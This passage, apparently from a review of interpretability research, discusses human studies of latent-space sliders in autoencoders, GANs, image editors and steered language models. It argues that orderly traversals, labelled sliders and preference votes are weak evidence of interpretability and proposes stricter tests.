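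Ross and colleagues found that people could answer without understanding anything. The autoencoder's "high" curves all looked much alike, so people could easily match a new curve to them. Rotation, one of the true factors, gives almost the same picture at its lowest and highest values. Layout also mattered, because when a traversal ran left to right across the page, people struggled to notice a shape moving left to right but almost always noticed one moving up or down.

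A single traversal also leaves out how sliders combine. Suppose that slider A moves a disc 1 pixel to the right per unit, and slider B moves it 0.8 pixels right and 0.6 up. Each traversal is perfectly even and never turns back. The target is 6 pixels straight above the disc, so the solution is to raise B by 10 and lower A by 8. Someone who doesn't know this might move B to the best position, then A, then B again:

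| Passes through both sliders | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels left to the target | 6 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Participants who thought aloud during the reconstruction task said that when they understood the sliders, they could go through the list once, knowing which way to move each. Otherwise, they watched the agreement percentage and went through the sliders repeatedly. One participant had trouble with two VAE sliders that each moved a shape diagonally. With separate sliders for horizontal and vertical position, one move would be enough.

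An orderly traversal is therefore weak evidence that people can use a latent space. A better test would be to give people all the sliders at once and ask them to reach a target they didn't choose.

### Handwritten digits

Handwritten digits have no list of true factors, so the researchers compared models they expected, based on other work, to differ in interpretability. InfoGAN is a GAN trained to keep part of its latent vector recoverable from the picture. The β-TCVAE is a VAE that penalises dependence between latent dimensions, and its semi-supervised version also uses labels to give the digit its own control. Another 105 people took part, 15 per model, with seven targets each.

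| Model | Latent dimensions | Targets reached | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 5 | 38% | 5.6 |
| VAE | 5 | 40% | 5.9 |
| InfoGAN | 5 | 51% | 5.7 |
| β-TCVAE | 5 | 62% | 5.0 |
| Semi-supervised β-TCVAE | 5 | 73% | 3.4 |
| Plain autoencoder | 10 | 35% | 5.3 |
| Semi-supervised β-TCVAE | 10 | 71% | 4.4 |

The 35% for the larger autoencoder is probably too high, because the researchers excluded anyone who reached none of the seven targets. That left only 42% of the participants for that model, compared with 88% for the larger semi-supervised one.

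The VAE did barely better than the plain autoencoder, although its noisy encoder should favour a smoother decoder. This suggests that any smoothness the noise added didn't help much, but only weakly, because nobody measured how smooth either decoder was.

In a separate study, ten people thought aloud while using three of the models, and all ten mentioned how much it helped to choose the digit directly in the semi-supervised model. They did this with a row of unlabelled buttons. This control, which people found the most helpful, was neither smooth nor monotonic, because pressing a button changed the picture at once and the shapes of digits have no natural order.

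### Ratings of directions found without labels

Voynov and Babenko (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space*, asked people to judge traversals rather than use sliders. Their method learns a set of directions together with a network that predicts, from the images before and after a move, which direction the move took and how far it went. Directions that are easy to tell apart should each change something different.

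Eleven assessors, all with a background in machine learning or computer vision, looked at traversals from ten random starting points per direction. They judged whether each direction works consistently from different starting points and whether it affects a single factor that is easy to interpret. A direction scored 1 if it met both criteria and 0 otherwise. The table gives the average over assessors and directions.

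| Directions | Digits | Anime faces | Celebrity faces | ImageNet pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Single latent dimensions | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| Learned | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.69 |

The learned directions did clearly better than random ones on three of the four data sets, but on celebrity faces the difference was only 0.01. This is weaker evidence than interactive reconstruction provides, because the assessors gave opinions about one direction at a time and never had to predict or produce anything. People outside the field might also have judged differently.

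A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer to testing smoothness. Voynov and Babenko varied the weight on guessing how far a move went. Without this part of the training, some directions abruptly turned every picture into the same one. Here are the results for digits:

| Weight on distance | 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rating | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
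| Directions the network identified | 88% | 90% | 88% | 87% | 75% |

Up to a weight of 0.5, the directions stayed about equally easy to tell apart, while the ratings rose from 0.27 to as much as 0.47. This suggests that people find directions with a graded effect easier to interpret. But each weight produced a new set of directions, so the ratings don't compare smooth and abrupt versions of the same change. At a weight of 2, most of the directions had much the same effect, such as zooming.

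### Slider studies from 2025 and 2026

Designers of image editors have recently begun to treat an uneven slider as a fault in itself. In *UniSlider*, Serrano-Lozano, Ceylan and colleagues (2026) describe dead zones where moving the slider changes nothing, jumps, and reversals where moving it forward partly undoes the edit. They trained an image editor so that the perceptual distance from the original grows in proportion to the slider's value, then adjusted the slider's scale to remove the remaining unevenness.

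In a comparison of seven methods on 300 edits, UniSlider had the most even steps, with a ratio of standard deviation to mean of 0.65, and scored 83% on both measures in a user study. FlowSlider was nearly as even, at 0.68, but did worst with users, at 14% and 27%, and was by far the worst at preserving the identity of the original picture. Across the seven methods, the rank correlation between evenness and the user-study scores is only 0.29 on one measure and 0.21 on the other. An automatic score of how fully each method carried out the edit has correlations of 0.96 and 0.68 with the same two measures. Seven methods are too few for firm conclusions, but users seem to have cared more about getting the edit they asked for than about even steps.

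Other preference votes have the same problem. In *CompSlider* (2025), people preferred the new sliders over an older method by up to 54.66% to 34.16%. The paper describes its method as having better continuity, control and consistency, but a single vote can't show which of these led to the preference.

In *LatentGandr*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 15 students to rebuild pictures of wild animals made by StyleGAN2. The students used one interface with eight sliders and another where they picked a neighbourhood on a map of the latent space, then chose from grids of images. Accuracy was similar, but the map and grids took more time and more actions. StyleGAN2's training includes a term that encourages smoothness, but this evidently wasn't enough to make the controls clear. In both interfaces, the students found it somewhat unclear which features each control affected, and several complained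 that one slider changed multiple features or that sliders overlapped.

People report something similar with text. *DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) sampled 30 answers to a prompt and found the directions in which the model's activations varied most. Another language model named these directions, and 16 people used them as sliders for qualities such as formality or urgency. On a scale from 1 to 7, the median rating for whether the text changed as expected was 5. The median for whether sliders changed only what their labels described was 4.5, which was not reliably above the neutral 4. Participants found revising with the sliders much easier than writing prompts, but only half would choose them for their own writing.

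In *Steerable Chatbots*, Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues (2025) let 14 people use a slider to steer a chatbot's recommendations, for example between budget and luxury. The slider's setting correlated at 0.54 with the preference expressed in the answers, but participants didn't feel significantly more in control than with prompts alone. The researchers had limited the slider to strengths at which the model's response was nearly linear, so participants never tried an abrupt slider for comparison.

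*SliderEdit++* (Zarei, Nag and colleagues, 2026) scores monotonic progression, continuity and disentanglement separately, as a human study would need to, but it uses AI models as judges. *FreeSliders* (Ezra, Zisling and colleagues, 2025) extends slider tests to video and sound, also with automatic scores.

None of these studies varies smoothness or monotonicity while keeping disentanglement fixed. Such an experiment would be fairly simple, because it only requires changing where each picture falls on a slider, not the pictures themselves. People could rebuild targets with the same decoder under three conditions: a slider that changes the picture at an even rate, one that squeezes most of the change into a short stretch, and one with its segments in scrambled order. Each slider would still control the same single factor. Serrano-Lozano and colleagues already have most of what the first two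 conditions need, since they can run the same trained editor with and without the adjusted scale.

### Selected examples

Papers often illustrate a latent space with a few attractive traversals, but the ratings from Voynov and Babenko show that this can be misleading. Their method learned 200 directions for celebrity faces. Assessors approved 29% of random directions, so they would approve about 58 out of 200. Someone could choose eight orderly traversals from those 58 for a figure without having discovered anything.

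Researchers can avoid picking favorable examples by fixing the directions and starting points before looking at any outputs, including random directions for comparison, and reporting the share that passes. Voynov and Babenko used the same starting points for every set of directions, so that no set would look better because of a lucky choice. Interactive reconstruction avoids the problem because the program picks the targets at random.

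### Invented labels

People easily find a name for a gradual change, whether or not the name is right. When Ross and colleagues let participants label the sliders for digits, one β-TCVAE dimension received the labels "thickness", "0-1", "closedness" and "2-0". Each label probably fitted the digits that the participant saw. One dimension of the semi-supervised model received "rotate", "Rotation", "LR Skew" and two similar labels, and this agreement is much better evidence that the dimension has a meaning.

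One control is to check whether people independently give a slider the same label. Another is to give the label to new people, show them two outputs from a new starting point, and ask which has the higher slider value. Someone guessing would be right 50% of the time on average, and would get 15 or more out of 20 right only about 2% of the time.

In the DimSteer study, participants saw names such as "Vividness" before they judged whether the sliders matched them. Some of their approval may reflect a willingness to see what the name suggests. Studies that use labelled sliders therefore need a further check. Adding a few sliders with random directions and plausible names would show how much of the approval comes from the names alone.

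### Blurred decoders

A decoder that produces blurry images can look orderly to people, just as it gets a good perceptual path length. Interactive reconstruction also favors such a decoder, because each model generates the targets that people try to match with its sliders. If a decoder always produced the same image, it would match every target before anyone moved a slider.

Ross and colleagues considered this explanation. On digits with five latent dimensions, the β-TCVAE had a larger reconstruction error than the plain autoencoder (25.4 against 15.5), so its smaller variety of pictures may have made targets easier to hit. But this can't account for the whole pattern. The semi-supervised model had a lower error than the β-TCVAE (20.8), yet people did better with it. For curves, the decoder with the true factors had no reconstruction error and gave the best results.

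A stricter test would compare models with similar reconstruction errors, or give every model the same real pictures as targets. For sliders, Zarei and colleagues multiply each evenness score by the strength of the edit:

$$\bar U = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} e_i \, \exp\!\big(-\operatorname{std}(d_i)\big)$$

Here M is the number of sliders, d_i holds the perceptual distances between successive images for slider i, and the weight e_i runs from 0 for no visible edit to 1 for a full one. A slider that changes nothing has perfectly even steps, but the weight makes its score 0 instead of 1. The weight doesn't penalize every kind of blur. A decoder that ages a face convincingly while smearing the hair and background keeps its full weight, so image detail needs a separate measurement.
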